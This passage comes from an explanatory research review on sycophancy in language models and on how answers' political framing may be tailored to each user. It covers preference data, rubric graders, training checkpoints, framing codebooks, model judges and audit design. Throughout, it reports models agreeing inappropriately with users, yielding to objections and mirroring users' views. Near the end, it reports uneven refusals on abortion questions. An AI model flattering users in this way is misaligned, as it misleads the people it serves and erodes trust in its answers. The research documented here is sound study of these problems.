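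Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which predicts which answers people will like and provides the reward in training. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a helpful correction 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Training with the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy, while selecting the highest-scoring of several answers reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers suspected that earlier stages contribute to it.

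Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a stricter definition of sycophancy that excludes agreeing with a user who is right. They first had a model judge whether each of the user's claims was valid, false, contested or impossible to verify. They then calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. They did this for HH-RLHF, for Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public website that compares models, and for Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

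| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| False moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small in percentage points, and in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment the two answers were equally agreeable in more than half of the pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the totals but is less reassuring for politics, because political questions mostly involve contested moral claims, for which the gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are well above average.

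The gaps also depend on who does the rating. Chatbot Arena's voters are often judging answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment's annotators were taking part in a project on diverse values. (Some of the Meta researchers also helped create Community Alignment.) Even a dataset that rewards agreement only with valid claims could teach a model to agree whether or not a claim is valid. Researchers would have to train models on the data to find out whether this happens, and this part of the study only examined the ratings.

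### Graders that reward empathy

Developers increasingly have a model grade answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspected that a rubric for an attractive value such as empathy might accidentally reward agreement. They started with about 3,600 values and selected 20 that seemed especially likely to do this, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favours answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

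For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The model wrote a group of answers to each prompt, the grader scored them, and training made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Because of the division by $\sigma$, a rubric can influence training strongly even if it separates the answers by very little. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a slight bonus for validating the user decides which one the model learns from.

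After 1,000 training steps, the models with the value-emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for the models with the opposite rubrics. The difference of 2.95 points is small, but it had the same sign for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the difference came from emphasising the values and the rest from suppressing them.

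The researchers chose the 20 values because they expected an effect. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meaning rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often companies' rubrics do.

### What a profile adds at the time of use

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim that a model might agree with too readily. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

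In control tests, a profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depends on the profile's content, not just its presence. A long series of maths, science and coding questions reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while a long personal conversation raised it by about two points, even when it came from a different invented user. This may explain an odd result in the study by Jain and colleagues, where other people's conversations made some models more agreeable. The cause may have been the social content of those conversations rather than their length.

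Inappropriate agreement varied more with how users presented their claims than with the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and with 14.0% of those whose writers invited it.

The profile effect would probably be smaller in a real account. Invented users state their preferences more clearly than real people do, and the researchers wrote each message to suit its profile. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

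The 2.95-point figure compares two ways of training a small model for 1,000 steps, while the 6.97-point figure compares two inputs to large models that had already been trained for months. The gap between them therefore does not show that context matters more than training. A profile can change an answer only because training has made the model sensitive to profiles.

### Agreement is not the same as framing

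All the Meta experiments measure agreement, so they would not detect a model that corrects a user's claim in that user's moral vocabulary. The grader also relies on reference information about whether a claim is valid, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to questions of values that lack such a reference.

One of their rubrics relates more closely to framing. It rewards "responsiveness" by having the grader favour answers that "agree with the user's framing and deliver on their intent". This rubric raised inappropriate agreement by 3.73 points compared with its opposite. The researchers didn't examine whether the model also began to select different facts or values for different users.

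### Comparing checkpoints of one model

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. If a behaviour is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, the training in between must have produced it or at least brought it out. Few developers release checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from small, fully open models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models at every major stage. In the most relevant test, users describe their background and beliefs and then ask which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language technology. A model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. The actual rates of agreement were as follows, in percent:

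| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. Across three benchmarks, the models had already reached at least 92% of their final score by the end of fine-tuning, before preference training. On this test, that percentage understates the importance of the later stages, because a score of 50 means no sycophancy. If we count only the excess over 50, each model had about half of its final sycophancy by the end of pretraining. Preference training added a noticeable amount for Tülu 3 and little or nothing for the other two models.

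OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the final stage of reinforcement learning. According to Ceron and colleagues, the data for that stage is mainly mathematics and code. Training that has little to do with politics can apparently change how a model treats political opinions a good deal.

Another of the benchmarks measures whether an answer accepts or challenges the premise of a user's statement, which is closer to framing than agreement is. Acceptance was already high in the pretrained models and changed little afterwards in most of them. This fits the text-prediction account, because a plausible continuation usually takes the preceding text for granted. Emotional validation, by contrast, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

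Other checkpoint studies seem to disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic at all. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to the habit of counting changed answers. They define a model's gap as the lead of its own answer over the one the user suggests, measured in log-probability, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead:

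$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

A user's suggestion can change a model's answer only if it shifts the scores toward the suggested answer by at least as much as the correct answer originally led. Suppose a suggestion shifts the scores by 2 at two checkpoints, but the correct answer leads by 1 at the earlier checkpoint and by 3 at the later one. Only the earlier model changes its answer, although the user influenced both equally. Post-training tends to make models firmer in their original answers, so counting changed answers can make the user's influence appear to have declined even when it hasn't.

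Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints. Every pretrained model among them shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Pretraining alone therefore teaches a model to consider who is speaking, as it must if the text-prediction account is right. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but appeared in all the post-trained ones.

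Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints of 30 models and found that most gave way to objections before post-training. Their test supplied the model's initial verdict on a moral story, whereas Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had reached themselves. A model labelled "pretrained" can also have seen a good deal of assistant-style text already. In OLMo 3 7B, giving way rose sharply when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining.

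Huang and Cai found that the pattern of which questions a model gives way on hardly existed in pretraining and took shape during post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, knowing how the model behaved just after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting the finished model's pattern. Knowing the behaviour of another model built on the same base removed only 19%. If framing works in a similar way, two chatbots built on the same base model could adapt to their users on different topics, and auditors would learn little about one from testing the other.

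Preference training can also create a bias, depending on the data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a bias towards harmless options appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct at the preference stage. It didn't appear in a related model whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of chat answers. Social stereotypes seem to be less affected. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the overall stereotype score of OLMo 2 1B stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 from supervised fine-tuning onwards.

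None of these studies checked whether a model's moral framing depends on the user. To test this, researchers could give every checkpoint of OLMo 3 the clinic question from each of the three users, have it argue the same side each time, and compare the moral vocabulary of the answers. A difference already present after pretraining would support the text-prediction account, though pretrained models follow instructions so badly that a weak result would be hard to interpret.

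### Retraining on altered data

Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour appears but not which data caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, as Feng and colleagues did with partisan text and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with rubrics.

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, show how narrow such an effect can be. They reworded factual claims in five styles, such as appeals to authority or to emotion, and trained models to say whether each claim was true. For false claims in one style, they reduced the penalty for mistakes. With suitable settings, this changed which false claims a model accepted while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The models judged claims rather than writing answers for different users, but the result suggests that a change in how a model responds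 to one kind of framing may not show up in an average score.

Researchers could test whether human preferences contribute to personalised framing by removing preference pairs in which the winning answer echoes the user's moral vocabulary more than the losing one does. If a model trained on the remaining pairs tailored its framing less than one trained on a random selection of the same number of pairs, human preferences would be part of the cause. A null result would be less informative, because preferences can also enter through the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues note that other models wrote a sizeable portion of the sample answers in their three models' data, and those models had already been through preference training.

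### Tracing an answer to documents

Data attribution tries to identify the training examples that contributed most to a particular output. The classical method estimates how the output would change if one example were missing. For personalised framing, the quantity to trace would be a difference between users. If $I(z, y \mid c)$ is the estimated effect of document $z$ on the log-probability of answer $y$ for a user with cue $c$, the document's contribution to the tailoring is

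$$T(z) = I(z, y \mid c_1) - I(z, y \mid c_2)$$

A document that made the model more likely to talk about order with every user would score about zero, while one that did so only with users who write about discipline would score high.

Researchers have hardly begun to apply attribution to questions like this, and the tools have serious limits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the classical calculation as intractable at its scale and instead searches for training passages that resemble the output. This is only a proxy for influence, since a passage can resemble an answer without having caused it. Proper checks require retraining the model, which took about 5,700 GPU hours for the grammatical questions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

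Different methods may also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a method that works on the style of a text as well as its facts, and its results agreed well with models retrained from scratch. Framing is partly style, so a method like this might be able to trace it. But attribution needs the training data, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish, so only those companies could do the tracing for their products.

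## How can the framing of a single answer be measured?

To compare the answers that different users receive, researchers first have to record the framing of each answer in a form that other people can check. Studies of news usually use a codebook, which lists and defines categories and gives rules for when each one applies. A coder marks the categories that a text contains. The coder can be a person, a program that counts words, a trained classifier or a language model.

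### Two codebooks and a poor fit

*Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) introduced a well-known codebook for political news. It groups issue-specific frames under 15 general dimensions, so that researchers can compare, say, coverage of immigration with coverage of smoking. For *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), annotators marked every dimension they found in several thousand news articles. A later version of the corpus contains 20,037 articles from 13 American newspapers, according to *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020).

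Several dimensions look relevant to the clinic case. Legality covers the rights, freedoms and authority of individuals, companies and government. Fairness and equality covers how a policy distributes rights, responsibilities and resources. The nearest category to law and order, which *The Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) calls "crime and punishment", covers the enforcement of laws and its effects.

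The legality answer fits this scheme well, but the empathy answer does not, because the codebook has no category for compassion. A coder would probably mark it as health and safety, the same category they would give a dry report on infection rates. The hierarchy answer fits worst. Its point about officials losing control might count as crime and punishment, and its point about the standing of long-time residents as fairness. Its point about who runs the clinics could even count as legality, since that dimension includes the authority of government.

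Moral foundations have the opposite problem, since they include no separate category for legality. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 marked authority in a Reddit comment that scolded someone for not calling the police about a missing cat. It also marked authority in a post calling for France to remove a dictator, because the category includes challenges to authority as well as respect for it. A high authority score could therefore come from an answer that discusses order, discusses the law or attacks the people in charge.

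The policy codebook puts some talk of authority under legality, while the moral foundations put much talk of law under authority. Coding each answer with both schemes separates the three clinic answers better than using either alone. Researchers could also write a new codebook with hierarchy, legality and empathy as its categories, but they would have to show that people can apply it consistently.

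### How well people agree

Raw agreement is a poor test of consistency. If only 10% of answers mention the law, a coder who never marks legality will be right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the lazy coder both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and researchers often treat values above 0.6 as reasonably reliable. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with more than two coders.

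Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, applied codebooks for 14 published political science studies to 100 texts each, without discussing difficult cases. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.87 for negative campaigning, 0.46 for moral rhetoric and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. This is discouraging because hierarchy and empathy resemble moral and emotive rhetoric more than they resemble negative campaigning.

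Better instructions help a lot. On one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. For the clinic answers, such a rule might count a passage as legality only if it refers to what a law, contract or official rule requires or permits. This would include "the charter makes officials responsible" but exclude "Officials should keep control".

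### Word lists

The simplest method is to count words from a fixed list. *MoVa* (2025) describes the main lists for moral language. Experts chose about 32 words per foundation for the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, and a later extended version has 3,270 words, each with a probability of belonging to each foundation. Word counts take little compute and give the same result every time, and anyone can inspect the list. However, they don't account for context, so "the law requires this" and "no law requires this" get the same score. The original dictionary also lists "law", "legal", "order" and "control" together under authority, which makes it nearly useless for telling the hierarchy answer from the legality answer.

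Skorski and Landowska note that dictionaries have poor precision compared with trained models, meaning that many of the passages they flag do not express the foundation in question. A possible example comes from *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had three models write attacks on government press releases using 23 persuasion techniques, then counted moral words. In GPT-4's texts, appeals to authority scored highest on authority, as expected. But "flag waving", an appeal to national pride, scored 0.38 on care and only 0.23 on loyalty. Kao and colleagues attribute this to a shared sense of unity and concern. It may have more to do with the dictionary, since the original care list includes words beginning with "defen" and "secur", and most of the press releases came from defence agencies.

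Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used word lists more carefully. They had three models write encyclopedia articles on the same subjects with the persona of a neutral scientific writer, a left-leaning writer or a conservative writer. The topics were the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon. A program then counted how often words from 24 lists appeared per 1,000 words. One list, for criticism of colonialism, includes "plunder" and "dispossession", while its positive counterpart includes "trade" and "infrastructure". Because every comparison is between articles on the same subject, a difference can't arise just because one persona wrote about more violent events.

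Across all the sampled articles, the left-leaning persona averaged 3.5 critical words per 1,000 and the conservative persona 2.1. The gap was largest on Dutch colonisation, at up to 5.6 words per 1,000. The personas also favoured different people and institutions. In articles on civil rights, the left-leaning persona mentioned Malcolm X and grassroots groups more often, and the conservative persona mentioned Lincoln and Congress more often. Fact-checking would have missed nearly all of these differences, because the share of checkable claims that were correct differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas writing with the same model on the same topic.

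On civil rights, the neutral persona used more words from the progressive list than the conservative persona did, and more from the conservative list than the left-leaning persona did. Saeed and Razniewski think that neutral articles cover more of the subject, which is plausible. A high count on one list can therefore come from either a one-sided article or a thorough one, so researchers need to look at opposing lists together. Some of the words are also weak evidence of framing. The conservative list includes "king" and "reverend", so any article about Martin Luther King will score on it.

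The personas in this experiment were assigned to the model, and no user was involved. But the same lists could be used to score answers given to different users, as long as the question stayed the same.

### Classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have coded, so it can use context that a word list ignores. A model judge needs only the codebook and the text. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared both with human coders on news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers developed seven frames, such as sexual stigma and public health failure, and defined each by Entman's four parts of a frame. They then coded 100 articles, discussed their differences and coded the articles again.

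| Coder | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| Two people, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Naïve Bayes, a classifier that uses word counts | 83% | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa, a classifier that uses context | 86% | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, with instructions only | 80% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions only | 87% | 0.63 |

The averages don't show how much performance varied between frames. DeBERTa did better than Claude on the two most common frames but had a kappa of only 0.24 on global relations, which appeared in ten of the articles. Claude's kappa was 0.95 on racial disparities and the debate over the name "monkeypox", which has a distinctive vocabulary, but only 0.42 on epidemic preparedness, where the human coders had also struggled in their first round. Classifiers tend to do worse on kinds of text they were not trained on, so one trained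 on newspapers would need to be tested again before anyone used it on chatbot answers.

Kunjar and colleagues conclude that people are still indispensable, whereas Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the seven studies where human agreement was higher, average alpha was 0.61 among the three people and between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest. The difference between the two results may come partly from discussion among the coders. The second-round coders in the mpox study had talked through their disagreements, and the researchers scored the models against the resulting labels, whereas Nakamura and colleagues allowed no discussion. It seems that a good model applies a written codebook about as well as a careful person who has only the codebook, and that people do better once they have worked out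 what it means. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind current models.

Skorski and Landowska compared language models with nearly 700 human annotators at detecting moral foundations in tweets, Reddit comments and news. Since the annotators often disagreed, they used a statistical model to estimate both the correct labels and each annotator's reliability. On average, the language models missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for human annotators. But the models also detected a foundation in 16.1% of cases where it was absent, compared with 10.1% for humans. Claude Sonnet 4 detected care in 35.8% of the tweets where it was absent.

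These errors matter even if they are the same for every user. If a judge misses a share $m$ of the real cases and raises false alarms in a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (1 - m - f) \times \text{true difference}$$

Suppose care appears in 50% of the answers to one user and 30% of the answers to another. With the models' average error rates, the measured shares would be about 48% and 35%, so the true gap of 20 points would be measured as 13. With the human error rates, it would be measured as 7. A study that finds no difference in framing may therefore have measured framing too inaccurately to detect one.

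*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the reverse, that models miss a lot of moral content and that classifiers trained for the task do better. The definition of a correct label may explain part of the conflict. Skorski and Landowska note that models look worse at finding moral content when content counts as moral if even one annotator marks it. Because human labels are this inconsistent, published accuracy figures are only a rough guide, and researchers should test a judge on answers like the ones they plan to rate.

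### Slant scales and pairwise comparison

The slant scales in the studies of stated ideology and memory make thousands of answers easy to compare, but they don't record the reasons an answer gives. Direct ratings on such a scale can also be too coarse. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025), a model rated overclaiming in the abstracts of machine learning papers from 1 to 10, and most ratings landed on 2 or 3. The researchers got a much finer scale by having a judge compare two texts at a time. They first had a model write 30 versions of each abstract, from cautious to visionary, using the same methods and results. The judge then decided which of two versions made the stronger claims. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the rhetorical strengths of the two versions, the chance that the judge picks A is

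$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

A version with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. Each text's score is calculated from the results of many comparisons. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 88.4% of the comparisons the raters checked.

To adapt this to framing, researchers could write a set of reference answers that all recommend opening the clinics and contain the same facts, but appeal to order to different degrees. A judge would compare a real answer with each of them. Eight references might be enough, since scores based on eight of the 30 versions correlated at more than 0.89 with scores based on all 30. This would measure tone and wording well. But an answer can also frame an issue by choosing different facts, and it would then no longer match the references in content.

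### How an answer addresses the reader

Two answers can raise the same consideration and still treat the reader differently. "We need to keep order in our clinics" places the writer in the reader's community, while "some residents worry about order" does not. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, built a tool called FRANZ to measure features of this kind. For each answer, model judges decide:

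- whether it takes an insider's position in the culture under discussion;
- whether it generalises about a group of people;
- whether it contains humanlike cues, such as empathy or validation;
- whether it follows four conversational maxims, which concern reliability, the amount of information, relevance and clarity.

Pawar and colleagues applied FRANZ to about 1.1 million answers that three small models gave to questions from country-specific Reddit forums. The models mostly wrote as outsiders. When they wrote as insiders, the judges were more likely to find the answer empathetic, validating or emotional.

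Two people checked 150 answers for each feature. They agreed with the judge's empathy labels about 95% of the time, but when it labelled an answer as generalising, they agreed only 71% of the time. For relevance, one person agreed 51% of the time and the other 73%. Even the high figures may be somewhat inflated, because the checkers saw the judge's label and said whether it was correct, and it is easier to agree with a label than to choose one from scratch.

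FRANZ doesn't measure political leaning, though Pawar and colleagues suggest adding it. FRANZ would complement a codebook of frames, since an answer could adopt a user's voice without their priorities, or the reverse.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

None of these methods directly measures omission. A count of zero caring words doesn't identify which relevant point about patients is missing from an answer. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their factual scores don't capture omission, so an article can be accurate and still editorially unbalanced.

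One way to measure omission is to list the considerations relevant to a question before reading the answers. A coder then records which ones each answer includes, where each first appears and how much of the text it takes up. The following table gives the position of each consideration and its share of the words in the three clinic answers, using invented lengths. The remaining 10% of each answer is the recommendation.

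| | Hierarchy answer | Legality answer | Empathy answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stance | For opening | For opening | For opening |
| Policy frames | Crime and punishment, fairness (both doubtful) | Legality, resources | Health and safety |
| Moral foundations | Authority | Authority, fairness | Care |
| Officials' control of the clinics | 1st, 50% | – | – |
| Standing of long-time residents | 2nd, 30% | – | – |
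| Treatment the law requires | – | 1st, 50% | – |
| Funds the city may spend | – | 2nd, 40% | – |
| Illness made worse by delay | 3rd, 10% | – | 1st, 65% |
| Fear of officials | – | – | 2nd, 25% |
| Waiting times for current patients | – | – | – |

A simple yes-or-no record would show that the hierarchy and empathy answers both mention delayed treatment. The position and length show that it is an afterthought in one and the main point in the other. To put a number on the difference between two answers, let $s_k$ be the share of words that each gives to item $k$, counting the recommendation as an item:

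$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |s_k^A - s_k^B|$$

$D$ is 0 if two answers divide their space identically and 1 if they have nothing in common. It is 0.8 between the hierarchy and empathy answers and 0.9 between the legality answer and either of the other two, even though all three take the same stance.

The result depends heavily on the list. Researchers can see that no answer mentions waiting times only because someone included them in the list. If researchers built the list from the models' own answers, it would leave out any consideration that all the models ignore. In the mpox study, a language model developed its own set of frames from the articles, but these corresponded to only five of the seven that human coders had identified. A better list would combine points from many answers with points from people who favour opening the clinics, people who oppose it and people who know how the clinics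 operate.

Splitting one broad consideration into three also gives it more weight in a count of missing items, and a short answer will leave out more than a long one. Researchers should therefore fix the list in advance and ask for answers of similar length. They also have to decide how to count a sentence that covers two considerations, such as one about an infected patient who avoids the clinic because she fears the police. Applying the same rule to every answer matters more than which rule they choose.

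LLMpedia (Saeed and Razniewski) measures selection more roughly, without a list, by comparing the section headings of articles on the same subject. GPT-5-mini's headings overlapped by only 2% to 6% between personas on the three main topics, while Llama 3.3 70B reused most of its headings. Differently worded headings can cover the same points, so low overlap shows where to look for omissions but doesn't identify them.

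### Errors of a model judge

A model judge may be politically biased. If it rates every answer half a point too far to the right, the error cancels out when researchers subtract one user's score from another's. A judge that detects one side's framing more easily is a bigger problem. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used for training data missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. A judge might similarly classify talk of suffering as ordinary politeness and talk of order as ideology, and so find framing mainly in answers to conservatives.

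Researchers can test for this with arguments that share a framing but reach opposite conclusions. The empathy argument for opening the clinics is about people who put off treatment, and the one against is about patients already waiting in pain. A judge that scores empathy fairly should rate the two about equally. If it scores the first much higher, its empathy score partly reflects agreement with opening the clinics.

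Judges also react to style. In the FRANZ results, the link between insider positioning and empathy may come partly from the word "I". A sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" counts as evidence of both, although the instructions for judging insider positioning were not to rely on pronouns alone. The same model judged both features, so its errors on one could also coincide with its errors on the other. When Pawar and colleagues tried a judge from another developer on a test set, the two judges agreed 73% of the time. Researchers could test how much style matters by rewriting an answer in a warmer or more formal tone, keeping its considerations the same, and checking whether the framing score changes.

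The most serious risk for research on tailoring is that the judge finds out who the user is. FRANZ's judges read each question together with the answer. If a question mentions "illegal immigrants", the judge may expect a conservative answer and so read the answer as conservative. A blinded judge should get only the answer, or the answer with a neutral version of the question. Names, jobs and other personal details should also be removed from the answer. Researchers tried to ensure this in the audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts.

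The judge can't be fully blinded to the user, because the framing it has to measure is itself a clue to who the user is. Researchers can still check how much an explicit clue matters by adding "since you volunteer at a shelter" to the legality answer and changing nothing else. If the empathy score jumps, the judge is partly rating the person. But a reminder of the user's volunteering can be part of the appeal, so removing such phrases can also remove some of the framing. It therefore makes sense to score the answers with and without them.

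Using several judge models from different developers reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but the models can agree and still be wrong. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) tested whether models can spot moralising language and found that asking for explanations made the models agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate overall.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues measured it with an index that is 0 when all 13 models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, the index averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. Human coders with limited time should therefore read a random sample, to estimate the overall error rate, and then the answers on which the models disagree most.

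Some answers will remain doubtful even with a clear codebook. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of forcing each one into a category. Suppose 60 of 200 answers to one group of users clearly use a legality frame, 100 clearly don't and 40 could go either way. The share using the frame is then between 30% and 50%. If the range for another group is 55% to 65%, the second group got the frame more often, however the doubtful answers are coded. If it is 45% to 60%, the ranges overlap, and it's impossible to tell from the coding alone which group got the frame more often.

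## How can an auditor show that framing depends on the user?

Suppose the user who volunteers at a shelter gets the empathy answer and the one who writes about permits gets the legality answer. This is weak evidence of tailoring, because a language model picks each word partly at random and either user might have got a different answer a minute later. An auditor has to compare the distribution of answers for each user, meaning all the answers that user could get and how likely each one is. If the legality frame leads in 55% of the permit writer's distribution and 30% of the shelter volunteer's, the framing depends on the user, even though each of them will sometimes see the other's frame.

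*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists reasons other than chance why two people can get different results for the same search. The company may have updated its index between the two searches, the requests may have reached different data centres, the two people may live in different places, or one of them may be in an experiment the company is running. The same can happen with chatbots. Hannák and colleagues ran duplicate searches from control accounts and counted only the differences that exceeded those between the duplicates. On this basis, personalisation changed 11.7% of Google results for 200 real users and 15.8% of Bing results for another 100.

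They also found that one search can affect the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters returned its branches in Hawaii as well as in Boston. A chatbot with memory could carry over much more. An auditor therefore has to start a new conversation for each question and stop the product from saving anything. Otherwise, the first question becomes part of the model's information about the user when it answers the second.

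### Changing one thing at a time

The basic unit of an audit is a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for one cue. For the clinic question, an auditor could write a short profile and change one line from "The user volunteers at a shelter" to "The user prepares permit applications". *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* does this with an agent that searches the web, varying only the contents of memory while keeping the question and the available search results the same. If the results also varied, a difference in framing might come from the web pages the agent happened to find. But if a product also tailors its searches to the user, fixing the results removes part of the effect.

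An auditor also needs a comparison that carries no political cue. Replacing the profile with a line of similar length about a houseplant is better than leaving it out. Without a profile, models still adapt to the asker they assume, as Törnberg and Schimmel argue. The input is also shorter, which can change an answer for reasons unrelated to politics.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the most complete example of such an audit. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. In each conversation, the user revealed a randomly assigned position over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. There were 50 conversations for each combination of system,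 topic and position.

Two checks help to interpret a null result, in which a system treats all users alike. After the test question on the political topics, the user asked the system to place them on an ideological scale. On the three topics with five user positions, every system put the users in the right order, so a system that treated them alike had still recognised their differences. All six systems also mirrored the user on the pizza question, so all of them were able to mirror a user.

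Timoneda also counted refusals as results. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. An auditor who averaged only the answers would be comparing about a third of one group's conversations with a handful of the other's. Suppose the conservatives' answers averaged 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The true average would be 1.75 if the missing 65% would all have been 0, and 8.25 if they would all have been 10. A range that wide supports almost no conclusion about stance, but the difference in refusal rates is itself a finding.

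Users in this audit revealed their identity by giving opinions on the topic of the test question, so a system may have responded to the preceding argument rather than to the kind of person it inferred. Timoneda checked this by adding a question on gun control to the abortion conversations, and only Grok carried its accommodation over to the new topic. For the clinic question, the cue should therefore concern something other than clinics or immigration. The undecided users are a better baseline than the users without a persona, who skipped the seven opening messages. Like most earlier work, the audit measured stance. An audit of framing would also have to hold constant the side that the model argues.

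The auditor should alternate between the two profiles. If one profile's questions all came first, a model update halfway through would look like an effect of the user. Coders should not see which profile an answer belongs to. Before collecting answers, the auditor should write down the questions, the frames, the number of answers and the predicted direction of the difference. Timoneda registered such a plan in advance and amended it before the main analysis, raising the number of conversations in each combination from 3 to 50.

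### Subtracting the ordinary variation

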